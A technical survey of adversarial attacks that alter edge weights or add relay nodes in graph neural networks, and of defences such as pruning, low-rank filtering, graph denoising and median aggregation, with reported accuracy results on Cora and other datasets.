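The average paper in Cora has a weighted degree of about 4.9, including its self-loop, so under row normalisation, doubling one of its edge weights moves its average only 17% of the way to that neighbour's features. Even so, weight changes do about as much damage as edge flips, per change. Zhang and colleagues' Prob-PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 2.2 points with 1,000 flips, and SEA lowered it by 1.23 points with about 530 weight changes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different data splits and training settings.

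The evidence for SEA's effect is thin because it comes from one dataset and Wang gives no error bars. He also doesn't state how he split the data or whether the weights changed before or after training, so we can't tell whether this was an evasion or a poisoning attack. Such details can easily affect accuracy more than the attack does. In Kohli and Sikdar's experiments, for example, a GCN's accuracy on undamaged Cora was 83.33% in one set of tests and 86.96% in another.

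The preprint's versions also describe different attacks under the same name. In another version, Wang deletes and adds edges on Citeseer instead of changing weights. That version does specify the conditions, which are a standard data split and a GCN with frozen parameters. The deletion attack removes the edges with the lowest scores, because they join nodes with similar representations and so tend to support correct predictions. Deleting 10% of the edges this way lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.6%, compared with 67.4% for random deletion. Across all budgets, deleting by score lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points more than random deletion did. Part of that difference could be chance, because the random results are erratic, with an accuracy of 67.2% after deleting 15% of the edges but 67.9% after deleting 20%.

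The addition attack added one edge from each of 682 correctly classified test papers to whichever paper of another class had the highest spectral score. Accuracy on the 1,000 test papers fell by 3.3 points, a net loss of 33 correct predictions, equal to about one in twenty of the targets. In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the best single-flip attack changed 34.53% of a GCN's predictions on Citeseer. The targets and conditions were different, but the wide gap suggests that the spectral score is not a very good guide to which edge will flip a prediction.

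### IGA-LWP: following the gradient

*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an attack that changes edge weights without adding or removing edges. Its task is link weight prediction, in which a model estimates a missing edge weight from the rest of the graph. In the message network, the model would estimate how many messages Ana and Carla exchanged, using the other message counts. The results therefore don't show how many nodes a classifier would get wrong.

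The attacker in this setting knows the true weight of one target edge and wants the model to predict it badly. The motive need not be hostile. For example, a company that publishes a communication network might alter a few weights so that nobody can work out how close two particular people are.

The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate model to predict edge weights. The surrogate is a graph autoencoder with attention, which combines information from the neighbours of an edge's two endpoints. (Its abbreviation is also SEA, but it has nothing to do with Wang's attack.)
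2. Calculate the squared error of the surrogate's prediction for the target edge, and the gradient of this error with respect to every existing weight.
3. Find the weight with the largest gradient in absolute value. Raise it if the gradient is positive and lower it if the gradient is negative.
4. Recalculate the gradients on the altered graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker's budget is half the combined degree of the target edge's two endpoints. If each endpoint has ten edges, the attacker gets ten steps. The published algorithm does not prevent the attacker from choosing the same edge more than once, so several steps may change the same weight.

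Before training, Pu and colleagues replace each weight w by e^(−1/w), which lies between 0 and 1. Doubling a count from 1 to 2 raises the transformed value from 0.37 to 0.61, but doubling it from 15 to 30 raises the value only from 0.936 to 0.967. An error that doubles a large count therefore hardly changes the model's input, which gives some protection against faults in the raw data. This protection does not apply when an attacker edits the transformed values directly.

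The paper describes the size of each step inconsistently, as proportional to the gradient in one place and as a fixed amount in another. For the comparison attacks, the step is a fraction α of the edge's weight, but the paper doesn't give α's value. We therefore know how many steps the attacker took, but not how large the weight errors were.

The experiments used four weighted networks: the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, its metabolism, co-authorships among network scientists, and messages between students at a Californian university. In each of ten runs, Pu and colleagues attacked ten target edges that were not in the surrogate's training data. A global attacker could change any weight in the graph, while a local attacker could change only the weights of edges that share a node with the target. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true weights, where 1 is a perfect linear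 relationship.

| Network | No attack | Global, random | Global, IGA-LWP | Local, random | Local, IGA-LWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.425 | 0.410 | −0.118 | 0.362 | −0.109 |
| Metabolism | 0.655 | 0.655 | −0.135 | 0.569 | 0.039 |
| Co-authorship | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.607 | 0.631 | 0.557 |
| Student messages | 0.520 | 0.494 | −0.222 | 0.462 | −0.116 |

After the global attack, predictions no longer tracked the true weights in three of the four networks. The slightly negative correlations are plausible because the attack pushes each prediction away from the true weight, making it too low for high-weight edges and too high for low-weight edges.

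The global attack raised the typical error (root mean squared error) in the metabolic network from 0.100 to 0.210, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that ignores the graph and predicts the average weight for every edge would have had an error of about 0.133 at most, based on the model's reported error and correlation before the attack. The attacked model was therefore less accurate than this rule. By the same calculation, this was also true for the neural and student networks, but not for the co-authorship network.

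Results on the co-authorship network also show that the gradient method can miss the best attack. The local attack did more damage than the global one, with a correlation of 0.557 compared with 0.607, even though a global attacker can make every change that a local attacker can. Pu and colleagues point out that the edges with large gradients in this network tend to lie near the target. This explains why a local attack can do well, but not why it beat the global one. Choosing the steepest gradient at each step evidently led the global attack to a worse combination of changes.

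The random attack has little effect in its global version but more in its local version, although Pu and colleagues describe it as having little effect. In the co-authorship network, the local random attack lowered the correlation by 0.163, more than two thirds of the 0.237 lost under the local gradient attack. Choosing edges whose endpoints share many neighbours did slightly more damage there than choosing at random. In the student network, the same rule cut the correlation to 0.357, much lower than random choice did.

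Pu and colleagues tested whether the local attack transfers to other models by giving the altered graphs to a GCN and to DeepWalk and Node2Vec, which learn node representations from random walks. They report that the gradient-based changes caused the largest error in all three models on every network, but they show these results only in a figure and don't say whether they trained the GCN before or after changing the weights. The test shows that changes chosen using one model can make another less accurate, but the GCN was predicting edge weights here too.

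### PEANUT: new nodes with chosen weights

Kohli and Sikdar's attack inserts new nodes and edges rather than perturbing existing weights, but it depends on being able to give the new edges any weight. The attacker can see the trained network's final output for each node but not the network's parameters. The new nodes can do harm even though their features are zero.

New nodes act as relays. In the first layer, a new node has nothing to send, but it receives a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. In the second layer, it sends this sum back to all its neighbours, so nodes that are unconnected in the original graph can affect each other through it.

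Kohli and Sikdar work out the best weights for a two-layer network without ReLU, assuming that the attacker can write directly to the normalised matrix. Let S_v be the matrix of new coefficients, with one row per original node and one column per new node, and let H = XΘ be the features after multiplication by the parameters. The outputs of the original nodes then change by exactly

S_v S_vᵀ H.

S_vᵀ collects the features at the new nodes, and S_v sends them back. If the norm of S_v (here the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed Δ, the largest possible change comes from

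S_v = Δ u₁ vᵀ.

Here u₁ is the eigenvector of HHᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, and v is any vector of length 1. The entries of u₁ determine how strongly each original node connects to the new ones. This choice is the best because each unit of budget changes the output most in the direction of u₁.

According to the formula, doubling all the new weights quadruples the change, because each feature passes through the weights once on its way to the relay and once on its way back. The result doesn't depend on v, so one new node can do as much damage as a hundred if it gets the whole budget. Neither result necessarily holds exactly in a network that uses ReLU or normalises the weights after the attack.

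An attacker who doesn't know Θ can't calculate H, so Kohli and Sikdar use the network's outputs instead, which takes one query to the model and no training. If the outputs are log-probabilities, none of them is positive, so u₁ can have only nonnegative entries. The attack then needs no negative weights, which a defender might set to zero.

#### A large change is not always a harmful one

The formula maximises the change in the outputs, not the number of wrong predictions. In the four-node example with Θ = 1, u₁ is 0.5 for i, a and b and −0.5 for c. One new node with Δ = 1 adds 1 to the values of i, a and b and subtracts 1 from c's. This changes the outputs as much as any perturbation of that size can, but it moves every node's value towards the sign of its own feature. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge this problem and note that a prediction doesn't change if the order of the class scores stays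 the same.

Even so, the attack does serious damage on the citation graphs. With 10% new nodes, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.33% to 31.63% on Cora and from 83.63% to 41.38% on Pubmed. The macro F1 score, which counts every class equally, fell further, to 8.34% and 21.12%. A network that put every paper in the same class would have similar scores at the same accuracy: 6.9% on Cora, which has seven classes, and 19.5% on Pubmed, which has three. The relays probably send nearly the same mixture to every paper, and it outweighs what each paper receives from its real neighbours.

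#### How much do the chosen weights add?

The next table compares the eigenvector with random weights and with a simple rule based on each node's degree. The figures are for 5% new nodes with features of zero.

| Network and dataset | Eigenvector (points lost) | Random weights (points lost) | Degree rule (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified GCN, Cora | 41.58 | 33.32 | 10.63 |
| GCN, Cora | 39.01 | 30.77 | 10.18 |
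| GraphSAGE, Cora | 3.11 | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 10.08 | 7.93 | 1.89 |
| GIN, Citeseer | 44.49 | 45.25 | 40.67 |

On both graphs, random weights did about four fifths as much damage to the GCN as the eigenvector did. They did slightly more damage than the eigenvector to GraphSAGE on Cora and GIN on Citeseer. When Kohli and Sikdar gave the new nodes random features instead of zeros, the choice of weights mattered even less for the GCN on Cora. It lost 58.07 points with the eigenvector, 52.83 with random weights and 47.66 with the degree rule. Most of the damage therefore comes from attaching the new nodes, and choosing the weights carefully adds a smaller part.

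The budget helps explain why random weights do so well. Adding 5% new nodes to Cora means adding 135 nodes, and Δ is then about 663. One version of the paper limits the sum of the squared weights to Δ, which allows 663 edges of weight 1. The same budget also allows a weight of 0.043 between every new node and every one of the 2,708 papers. This adds about 5.7 to each paper's weighted degree, more than the 3.9 citation links that an average paper has. Small weights use little of the budget because they are squared, so an attacker can spread many of them over the whole graph. A later version allows even more, because it limits the sum of the squared weights to Δ².

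With small budgets, Kohli and Sikdar's attack, PEANUT, does not always do more damage than ATDGIA, an older attack that also optimises the new nodes' features. With 1% new nodes on Cora, a GCN lost 0.72 points under PEANUT and 3.78 under ATDGIA. With 5%, it lost 36.12 points under PEANUT and 12.78 under ATDGIA. On Pubmed, PEANUT did more damage even at 1%, with a loss of 4.33 points compared with 1.10.

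#### Binary edges and traffic forecasts

For networks that treat every edge as having a weight of 1, Kohli and Sikdar keep only the largest weights of each new node and turn them into ordinary edges. On Cora, this rule would leave about five edges per new node. They test this binary form only on molecules, where the network predicts a property such as solubility, so the results don't show how much the attack gains from real-valued weights on the citation graphs. They report the results in plots without exact figures and leave better binary variants to future work.

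Kohli and Sikdar also attacked traffic forecasts based on networks of road sensors, using the PEMS-BAY dataset and two versions of PEMSD7. The degree rule often did more damage than the eigenvector in these tests. The theorem covers only two linear layers, while a traffic model also processes how the measurements change over time, so the results don't contradict it. However, the eigenvector is no longer the best choice once the model departs far enough from the theory. The attack adds fictitious sensors, so these results don't show the effect of false distances or travel times between real ones.

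### When do random weight errors matter?

Random changes were harmless in SEA and in the global test of IGA-LWP, but the other results don't support the general conclusion that only a deliberate attacker can do damage through weights. How much a random error matters depends on what it strengthens, how close it is to the prediction in question, and how large it is compared with the correct weights.

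On Cora, random weight increases do less damage than random edge flips. Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 random flips lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 1.8 points, while Wang's random doublings of edge weights did not lower it. Very few pairs of papers are linked by a citation, so flipping a random pair nearly always adds an edge, usually between papers of different classes. Random weight increases, as noted earlier, mostly strengthen links within a class. They would lose this advantage on a graph without homophily.

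Much of the contrast between the global and local tests of Pu and colleagues comes from how far the changed edges are from the target edge. In the metabolic network, a node has about nine edges on average, so an attacker whose target joins two average nodes can change about nine weights. The graph has 2,025 edges, and about 16 of them share a node with the target. An attacker who picks nine edges at random from the whole graph has about a 7% chance of changing any of those 16. A local attacker who picks at random changes more than half of them, and the correlation falls from 0.655 to 0.569. A faulty sensor or a badly merged log can concentrate errors in the same way, because it may corrupt all the weights at one node.

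SEA and IGA-LWP are also hard to compare because they differ in what they target. SEA picks one set of edges for the whole graph, and the 1.23-point loss it causes is an average over all test papers, including many that have no altered edge. IGA-LWP makes a separate set of changes for each prediction and can alter a large share of the weights around it. Edge flips show a similar gap between attacks on the whole graph and attacks on single nodes. A weight attack aimed at one node's class could therefore be much more effective than SEA's result suggests, but neither Wang nor Pu and colleagues tested one.

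## Can wrong weights be caught or corrected before they are used?

An analyst can inspect or change a graph before the network aggregates over it. Nearly all published methods for doing so target edge flips or added nodes, so we mostly have to argue, not measure, whether they would stop a wrong weight. A defence can restore the correct number, which takes some evidence of what that number was. It can also weaken the edge until the wrong number no longer matters. (As before, results without a named source are algebra.)

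### Range checks

The simplest defence rejects weights that cannot be right. Kohli and Sikdar note that a single ReLU call on the adjacency matrix sets negative weights to zero. However, this leaves every incorrect positive weight unchanged.

A cap on large weights goes further. In the four-node example, a cap of 2 would keep i's average at 0.2 or above however far someone raised c's weight. The average falls to zero only when that weight reaches 3. A cap does not correct weights that are too low.

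It works here because all the correct weights are 1. In the message network, the correct weights are 15 and 9, and no cap can protect Ana. Her class depends on whether Ben's weight times 0.3 exceeds Carla's weight times 0.4, where 0.3 and 0.4 are the distances of their features from the cut-off of 0.5. If an attacker raises Carla's weight to the cap, Ben's weight can't be higher than hers, so Carla's product is always larger. With a cap of 15, Ana's average falls to 0.452. A tighter cap also distorts correct data. A cap of 12 cuts Ben's weight from 15 to 12 and puts Ana's average at exactly 0.5 even without an attack.

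Range checks are more useful when the weights follow a known formula. In the traffic networks that Kohli and Sikdar attacked, each weight is a function of the distance between two sensors. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, and very small values are set to 0. Any weight above 1 is therefore an error. A false 0.9 in place of 0.3 would pass the range check, but an analyst with a trustworthy road map could find the error by recomputing the weight. An analyst could recompute message counts only if someone had kept the messages.

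### Discarding the weights

If the analyst replaces every non-zero weight with 1, an attacker who can only change weights has no effect unless they set a weight to zero. This would not change the legitimate weights in Cora, which are all 1 already. It would undo Wang's attack, which raised a tenth of the weights from 1 to 2.

The exact rule matters if the attacker can also create edges. Kohli and Sikdar's attack can connect every new node to every paper with a tiny weight. With 135 new nodes on Cora, changing these weights to 1 would raise each paper's weighted degree by 135 instead of 5.7. Rounding to the nearest whole number would remove these edges, and rejecting any graph that contains values other than 0 and 1 would also keep them out.

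Kohli and Sikdar argue that libraries should enforce such input types themselves. GIN and GraphSAGE normally treat all edges alike, but common implementations aggregate by multiplying the adjacency matrix by the features, so they use any weights the user supplies. In their view, filtering the input would greatly reduce the worst effects of their attack.

Where weights carry real information, discarding them can do as much harm as an attack. With weights of 1, Ana's average is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.467, which puts her in sales, the same mistake Carla could cause by padding the log. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that some applications, such as traffic forecasting, need a weighted matrix. On the 228-sensor version of PEMSD7, one of their traffic datasets, their attack raised the mean absolute error of hour-long forecasts from 3.24 to 8.40. A check that every weight is 0 or 1 can't protect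 that model, because its legitimate weights are fractions.

### Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

Jaccard pruning, a 2019 defence against edge flips, compares the features of connected nodes. The Jaccard similarity of two nodes is the number of features that both have, divided by the number that at least one has. The method removes every edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. Two papers with 18 words each have a similarity of 1/35, or 0.029, if they share one word, and 2/34, or 0.059, if they share two. A threshold of 0.01 here removes only edges between papers with no word in common, while 0.05 also removes those between papers that share one word.

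In the four-node example, if +1 counts as having the feature and −1 as lacking it, node i has a similarity of 1 with a and b and 0 with c. Pruning doesn't use the weights, so it removes c's edge and i's average becomes 1 whether c's weight was 1, 2 or 100. This works because the harm from an inflated weight is proportional to the gap between the neighbour's feature and the average, and pruning removes the edges where that gap is likely to be large.

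The filter can fail, as it does in the message network, where everyone sends some code. All four people have the feature, so every pair has a similarity of 1 and the filter removes nothing. A double count of Ana's messages with Carla would still move Ana to sales. An analyst could instead prune by the difference between feature values. A limit of 0.35 would remove Ana's edge to Carla, whose value differs from hers by 0.4, and keep her edge to Ben, whose value differs by 0.3. Ana's average would rise to 0.781. But this would also delete a real working relationship, and the analyst would have to choose the limit without knowing which weights were wrong.

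Pruning is even worse when dissimilar nodes are correctly connected. In a network of buyers and sellers, every edge joins two different kinds of node, so a similarity filter could remove most of the edges. Such a filter also needs informative features. Ioannidis and Giannakis (2019) make this objection to feature-based defences in *Edge Dithering for Robust Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks*, and offer their own method, described below, for graphs without features.

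In 2026, Kohli and Sikdar tested Jaccard pruning and low-rank approximation, a filter that uses only the adjacency matrix. They used Cora and the simplified GCN without ReLU between its layers.

| Filter | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost, 1% new nodes | Points lost, 5% new nodes | Points lost, 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.90 | 0.73 | 41.58 | 58.74 |
| Jaccard, threshold 0.01 | 86.08 | 0.07 | 7.06 | 37.78 |
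| Jaccard, threshold 0.05 | 83.49 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 3.70 |
| Low rank, 20 components | 75.76 | 11.73 | 34.88 | 46.98 |
| Low rank, 200 components | 83.71 | 5.00 | 35.27 | 54.91 |

The new nodes' features were all zero in the first row and copied from random papers in the others. With copied features and no filter, the loss at 5% was 45.66 points. The stricter Jaccard threshold therefore prevented nearly all the damage, but it caused a loss of 3.4 points even on the clean graph.

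This result probably doesn't carry over to weight-only attacks. Kohli and Sikdar's attack connects each new node to papers all over the graph, and two randomly chosen papers seldom share many words. A weight-only attack uses real citations, which more often join papers on the same subject. The fairly small loss on the clean graph suggests that most useful citations survive the filter, and an attacker could inflate the weight of any that do.

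### Does GNNGuard keep the supplied weights?

GNNGuard (2020) also relies on similarity, but it recalculates the edges' influence before every layer. It compares connected nodes by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction. In the first layer it compares the nodes' original features, and in later layers it compares their hidden representations.

In GNNGuard's public code, the matrix built from these similarities replaces the usual propagation matrix. The supplied weights only mark which pairs are connected, so a wrong positive weight has no effect. This would fully protect against a weight-only attack, but it also discards the information in correct weights, as 0/1 edges do. In the message network, each person has a single positive feature, so all the vectors point in the same direction and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1. Ben and Carla would count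 equally for Ana, although Ben exchanged far more messages with her.

A developer could instead multiply the supplied weights by the similarities. This would preserve correct weights, but also errors between nodes with similar features, such as Carla's doubled count. Anyone who tests GNNGuard on a weighted graph needs to report which version they used, because the version without this multiplication doesn't use the supplied weights at all.

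GNNGuard's good results in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues come from binary graphs, where it had no real weights to lose.

### Low-rank approximation

Another defence, also from 2020, applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the whole adjacency matrix. SVD writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. The defence keeps only the strongest patterns, adds them together and passes the result to an ordinary GCN. It is meant for attacks that connect unrelated nodes, and it relies on the assumption that such edges show up mainly in the weak patterns, while the strong ones describe the communities in the graph.

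A wrong weight on an existing edge does not always raise the rank of the adjacency matrix. Without self-loops, the four-node graph's matrix has rank 2, and its two nonzero singular values are both √3, or about 1.73. If the weight of c's edge becomes 2, they rise to √6, or about 2.45, but the rank is still 2. A rank-2 approximation therefore reproduces the corrupted matrix exactly, including the wrong weight. A new edge between a and c would raise the rank to 4, so the same approximation would change the matrix.

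Whether wrong weights can be caught or corrected depends on the shape of the graph. In a large group whose members are all connected with equal weights, one inflated weight would stand out from the group's single strong pattern, and the approximation would spread the error thinly over the whole group. It would also spread out a correct high weight between two members who really are close.

The size of the error matters too. Raising one weight by δ can't change any singular value by more than δ, so small errors leave little to detect. Very large errors leave a strong trace, but it appears in the largest singular values, which the filter keeps. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as its largest entry, so a weight of 100 in a graph whose other weights are 1 produces a pattern far stronger than most others. The filter would keep the error and discard correct edges to make room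 for it.

The same reasoning explains why low-rank approximation did so badly in Kohli and Sikdar's test. Their attack puts its whole budget into a single pattern. With 5% new nodes, that pattern has a singular value of about 25 or more, while the typical value for Cora's own matrix is about 2. Keeping 20 components also lowered accuracy by 11 points before any attack. At 1% new nodes, the filtered networks lost more accuracy than the unfiltered one, although the comparison is inexact because the new nodes had different features.

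### Learning a cleaner graph

Pro-GNN, also from 2020, treats the adjacency matrix as something to learn along with the parameters. It starts from the observed matrix A and looks for a cleaner matrix M that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(M, Θ) + β₁‖M − A‖² + (β₂/2) Σ mᵢⱼ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² + β₃‖M‖₊ + β₄‖M‖₁.

- L is the usual training error on the labelled nodes.
- The β₁ term adds up the squared differences between M and A, which keeps M close to the observed graph.
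- The β₂ term penalises weight on edges between nodes with different features.
- ‖M‖₊ is the sum of the singular values, so the β₃ term favours a low rank.
- ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the β₄ term favours few or weak edges.

The numbers β₁ to β₄ set the importance of each term. The method alternates between improving M and improving the parameters, and keeps the entries of M between 0 and 1.

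We can work out what the β₁ and β₂ terms do to c's edge if we leave out the other terms and the division by degrees. Nodes i and c differ by 2, so the squared difference is 4. If the observed weight is w, the sum is smallest at

m = w − β₂/β₁.

The correction therefore doesn't depend on whether w is right. With β₂/β₁ = 0.5, a correct weight of 1 becomes 0.5 and a wrong weight of 2 becomes 1.5, so the error is still 1. The correction does help i, whose average under the wrong weight rises from 0.2 to 0.333, and an attacker has to raise c's weight to 3.5 instead of 3 to bring that average to zero.

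Squared differences also penalize correcting the largest errors the most. Moving a weight from 2 back to 1 adds 1 to the squared difference, while moving it from 100 back to 1 adds 9,801. On a binary graph, the limit of 1 solves this problem because it is enough to turn any inflated weight back into 1. On the message network, the same limit would turn both 15 and 9 into 1. Dividing all the counts by the largest one would bring them into range, but a single false count of 1,500 would then shrink Ben's weight to 0.01 and make Ana's self-loop dominate her average.

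Tenorio, Rey and Marques (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Network based on Graph Denoising*, criticise Pro-GNN for assuming that the true graph has a low rank and that connected nodes have similar features. Their own method also alternates between learning the graph and learning the parameters, but the user chooses how to measure the learned graph's distance from the observed one and what to assume about the true graph. They list noisy weights among the errors the method could handle. Such noise would affect only existing edges, and the user could choose a distance measure that suits it.

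Tenorio and colleagues then set the method up for added and deleted edges, using the sum of absolute differences as the distance. This measure would also be better suited to a few large weight errors, since correcting a weight from 100 to 1 adds only 99 times as much distance as correcting one from 2 to 1. They tested the method on small graphs of university web pages, rewiring links at random 50 times for each setting. On the Cornell graph, their network's accuracy stayed constant as they rewired more links, while the same network without denoising got worse. Pro-GNN did better than a plain GCN but worse than their method, which they attribute partly to Pro-GNN being built on a GCN, a poor fit for these graphs. They did not test wrong weights.

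Even with the right distance, the method needs evidence about the true weight, and the labels may not provide it. The analyst knows only Ben's and Dev's departments. When the log counts Ana's messages with Carla correctly, two layers give Ben 0.535 and Dev 0.292. If it counts them twice, the values are 0.427 and 0.340. A classifier can separate Ben from Dev in both cases by moving its cut-off, so the training error provides little evidence that the weight should change.

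Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness*, add a matrix of feature similarities to the adjacency matrix instead of trying to repair the graph. Nodes with similar features then influence each other more. They designed the method for random errors in the graph, and found that such errors can make a GCN less accurate than a network that uses only the features. Adding the similarities made the GCN significantly more accurate.

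Adding feature similarity to the edge weights would help in the four-node example. If the similarity is 1 for nodes with the same feature and 0 otherwise, the weights of the self-loop and the edges to a and b each increase by 1. Doubling c's weight then lowers i's average from 0.714 to 0.5, and c's weight would have to reach 6 to bring that average to zero. The wrong weight stays in the graph but makes up a smaller share of the total. The added similarities would also be misleading if the features were.

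### Edge dithering

Ioannidis and Giannakis generate several altered copies of a binary graph, keeping each existing edge with probability q₁ and adding each missing edge with probability 1 − q₂. The network aggregates over each copy separately and combines the results with trained coefficients, which can differ from node to node. Ideally, at least one copy restores a node's original neighbours, and training gives that copy's result a larger coefficient.

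With ten copies and q₁ = 0.9, the probability that at least one copy removes a given false edge is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Restoring a whole neighbourhood is less likely, because every edge must be right in the same copy. For a node with four true edges and one false one, the probability is about 49%, even if no copy adds any edges. The proof by Ioannidis and Giannakis gives about 65% for this case because it multiplies the separate chances that each edge is right in some copy. Their general conclusion still holds, since the true probability also approaches 1 as the number of copies grows.

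They tested the dithering method against an attack that adds or deletes edges around chosen nodes, on four graphs, with five different numbers of targets on each. It classified the targets more accurately than a GCN in 14 of the 20 comparisons, equally well in three and less accurately in three. The largest gain was on Cora, from 62.39% to 73.59%. Dithering may not explain the whole gain, because the two networks also differ in other ways, and in a separate test theirs did better even on graphs with no added edges.

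The procedure doesn't carry over directly to real-valued weights, because it depends on each edge having only two possible values. If an observed 1 is wrong, the correct value must be 0, and a random flip can restore it. A wrong weight of 18 has no single alternative, so a copy could delete Carla's edge but could not restore the correct weight of 9. Adding random noise to the weights instead would produce copies centred on the wrong value, so averaging them would reproduce the error. Training might favour copies in which the weight happened to be low, but only if those copies fit the labels better.

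Ioannidis and Giannakis tested noisy edge weights without using dithering. They connected each of 351 radar measurements to its 5 nearest neighbours in one graph and its 10 nearest in another, added random noise, and let the network combine the two graphs. Ioannidis, Marques and Giannakis (2020) extended the test to an artificial dataset in *Tensor Graph Convolutional Networks for Multi-relational and Robust Learning*. Both papers conclude that combining several graphs makes the network more robust to noise.

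This suggests that measuring the same connections in several independent ways is a more promising defence against wrong weights. Suppose three sources each give c's weight as 1, and an error changes one of them to 2. Using the mean, 1.33, makes i's average 0.385 instead of the 0.2 that a weight of 2 would give. The benefit disappears if all three numbers come from the same faulty log.

### When the attacker knows the defence

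In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account when choosing which edges to change. This is easy against Jaccard pruning, because the attacker can calculate which edges the filter will remove and ignore them. A gradient search does this automatically, since an edge the filter removes has a gradient of zero. Against low-rank approximation, the attacker can estimate how much of a change to each edge will survive the approximation, and choose edges based on both that estimate and the harm the change would do.

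Kohli and Sikdar adapt their attack only slightly. They avoid negative weights, and for the Jaccard test they copy features from real papers, because nodes with no features would have zero similarity to every other node and lose all their edges. They did not search for the features that would best evade the filter, so the 0.37-point loss in the table is not a worst case. Ngo and colleagues' figures for GNNGuard have a similar limit, because the attackers planned their flips on a substitute model rather than the defended network.

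In the message network, pruning edges makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because Carla can change a feature as well as a weight. If the analyst prunes edges between people whose code shares differ by more than 0.35, extra messages from Carla have no effect on Ana. But Carla can put more code in her messages and raise her code share from 0.1 to 0.2, which reduces the difference to 0.3 and keeps her edge in the graph. Her weight then has to exceed Ben's 15 to move Ana to sales, so she needs seven extra messages instead of the three she would need without the filter.

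## Can the network be made to tolerate wrong weights, and can that be proved?

The defences described so far act on the graph. A developer can instead leave the graph as it is and change the network, either in how it aggregates or in how it learns its parameters. Nobody then has to find the wrong weight, as long as it no longer changes the prediction. For some simple networks we can even prove that no error below a certain size will change it. (Results without a named source are again algebra.)

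### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an average's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can push the result arbitrarily far from the correct one. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to aggregation. A node starts with n correct inputs, including its own features, and an attacker adds m neighbours with any features. The breakdown point is the smallest value of m / (n + m) at which the result can become infinite.

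As the single-layer section mentioned, one bad neighbour can push the weighted mean to infinity, so with n correct inputs its breakdown point is 1 / (n + 1). That is 20% for node i in the four-node example, which has four inputs. The median is the middle value when the inputs are in order, or the average of the two middle values if their number is even. An attacker has to add as many neighbours as there are correct inputs to push it to infinity, so its breakdown point is 1/2, the highest possible.

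Chen and colleagues leave deletions out of the definition because removing neighbours can't make a mean infinite. Their test of every possible single-edge change is consistent with this choice. Adding one edge could change the predicted class of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora, while deleting one could change only 14.26%. On Citeseer the figures were 84.66% and 13.77%. A weight of zero has the same effect as a deletion, so the lower figures also apply when one weight at a node falls to zero. The test did not include any equivalent of a raised weight.

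Chen and colleagues replaced the mean in a GCN with either the median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fraction α of the values at each end and averages the rest. They set α to 0.45, which leaves only the middle one or two values for a node with up to ten inputs, so the trimmed mean is the same as the median. The average paper in Cora has about five inputs, which explains why the two methods performed almost identically.

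Nettack attacked 1,000 test nodes using one to five edge flips, and the network was not retrained. Direct attacks changed the target's own edges, and indirect attacks changed edges elsewhere. The next table gives a weighted average of accuracy over the five budgets, in which accuracy at five flips counts five times as much as accuracy at one.

| Dataset and attack | GCN (%) | Jaccard pruning (%) | Trimmed mean (%) | Median (%) |
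|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, direct | 13.7 | 25.9 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Citeseer, direct | 13.2 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| Pubmed, direct | 7.6 | 14.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| Cora, indirect | 63.3 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Pubmed, indirect | 60.8 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The median more than doubled the GCN's accuracy under direct attack on Cora. On the clean graph it scored 87.00%, compared with 86.60% for the GCN. It still misclassified most targets under attack, because many nodes have so few neighbours that a handful of new edges outnumbers them. Nettack chooses its flips using a plain GCN by default, so an attacker who knew about the median might have caused more errors.

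### Does the median use edge weights?

The median in Chen and colleagues' network depends only on the neighbours' values, and their trimmed mean counts all the values left after trimming equally. Neither uses edge weights, so a wrong positive weight has no effect on them, just as it has none when an analyst replaces every weight with 1. Like that replacement, both methods also discard the information in correct weights. In the message network, Ana's three inputs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so her median is 0.5, which is her own feature and tells us nothing about her department.

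A weighted median would keep the information. To find it, we sort the inputs by value, add up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and take the value at which the running total passes half of the weighted degree. If the total hits exactly half, we take the midpoint between that value and the next. Ana's inputs are Carla's 0.1 with weight 9, her own 0.5 with weight 1 and Ben's 0.8 with weight 15. The weights add up to 25, and the running total passes half of that, 12.5, only at Ben's value, so Ana's weighted median is 0.8 and she stays in engineering.

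Carla has more difficulty moving this median than the mean. With the mean, three extra messages are enough to put Ana in sales, but with the weighted median Carla needs seven. Counting her messages twice in the log still puts Ana in sales, because Carla then has 18 of the 34 units of weight and the median drops to 0.1.

The table compares the weighted median with the row-normalised mean in the four-node example, for two values of c's feature, to show what the median does and doesn't protect against.

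| Weight between i and c | Mean, c = −1 | Weighted median, c = −1 | Mean, c = −10 | Weighted median, c = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.818 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | −1.750 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 0.017 | 1 | −4.407 | 1 |
| 3.1 | −0.016 | −1 | −4.590 | −10 |

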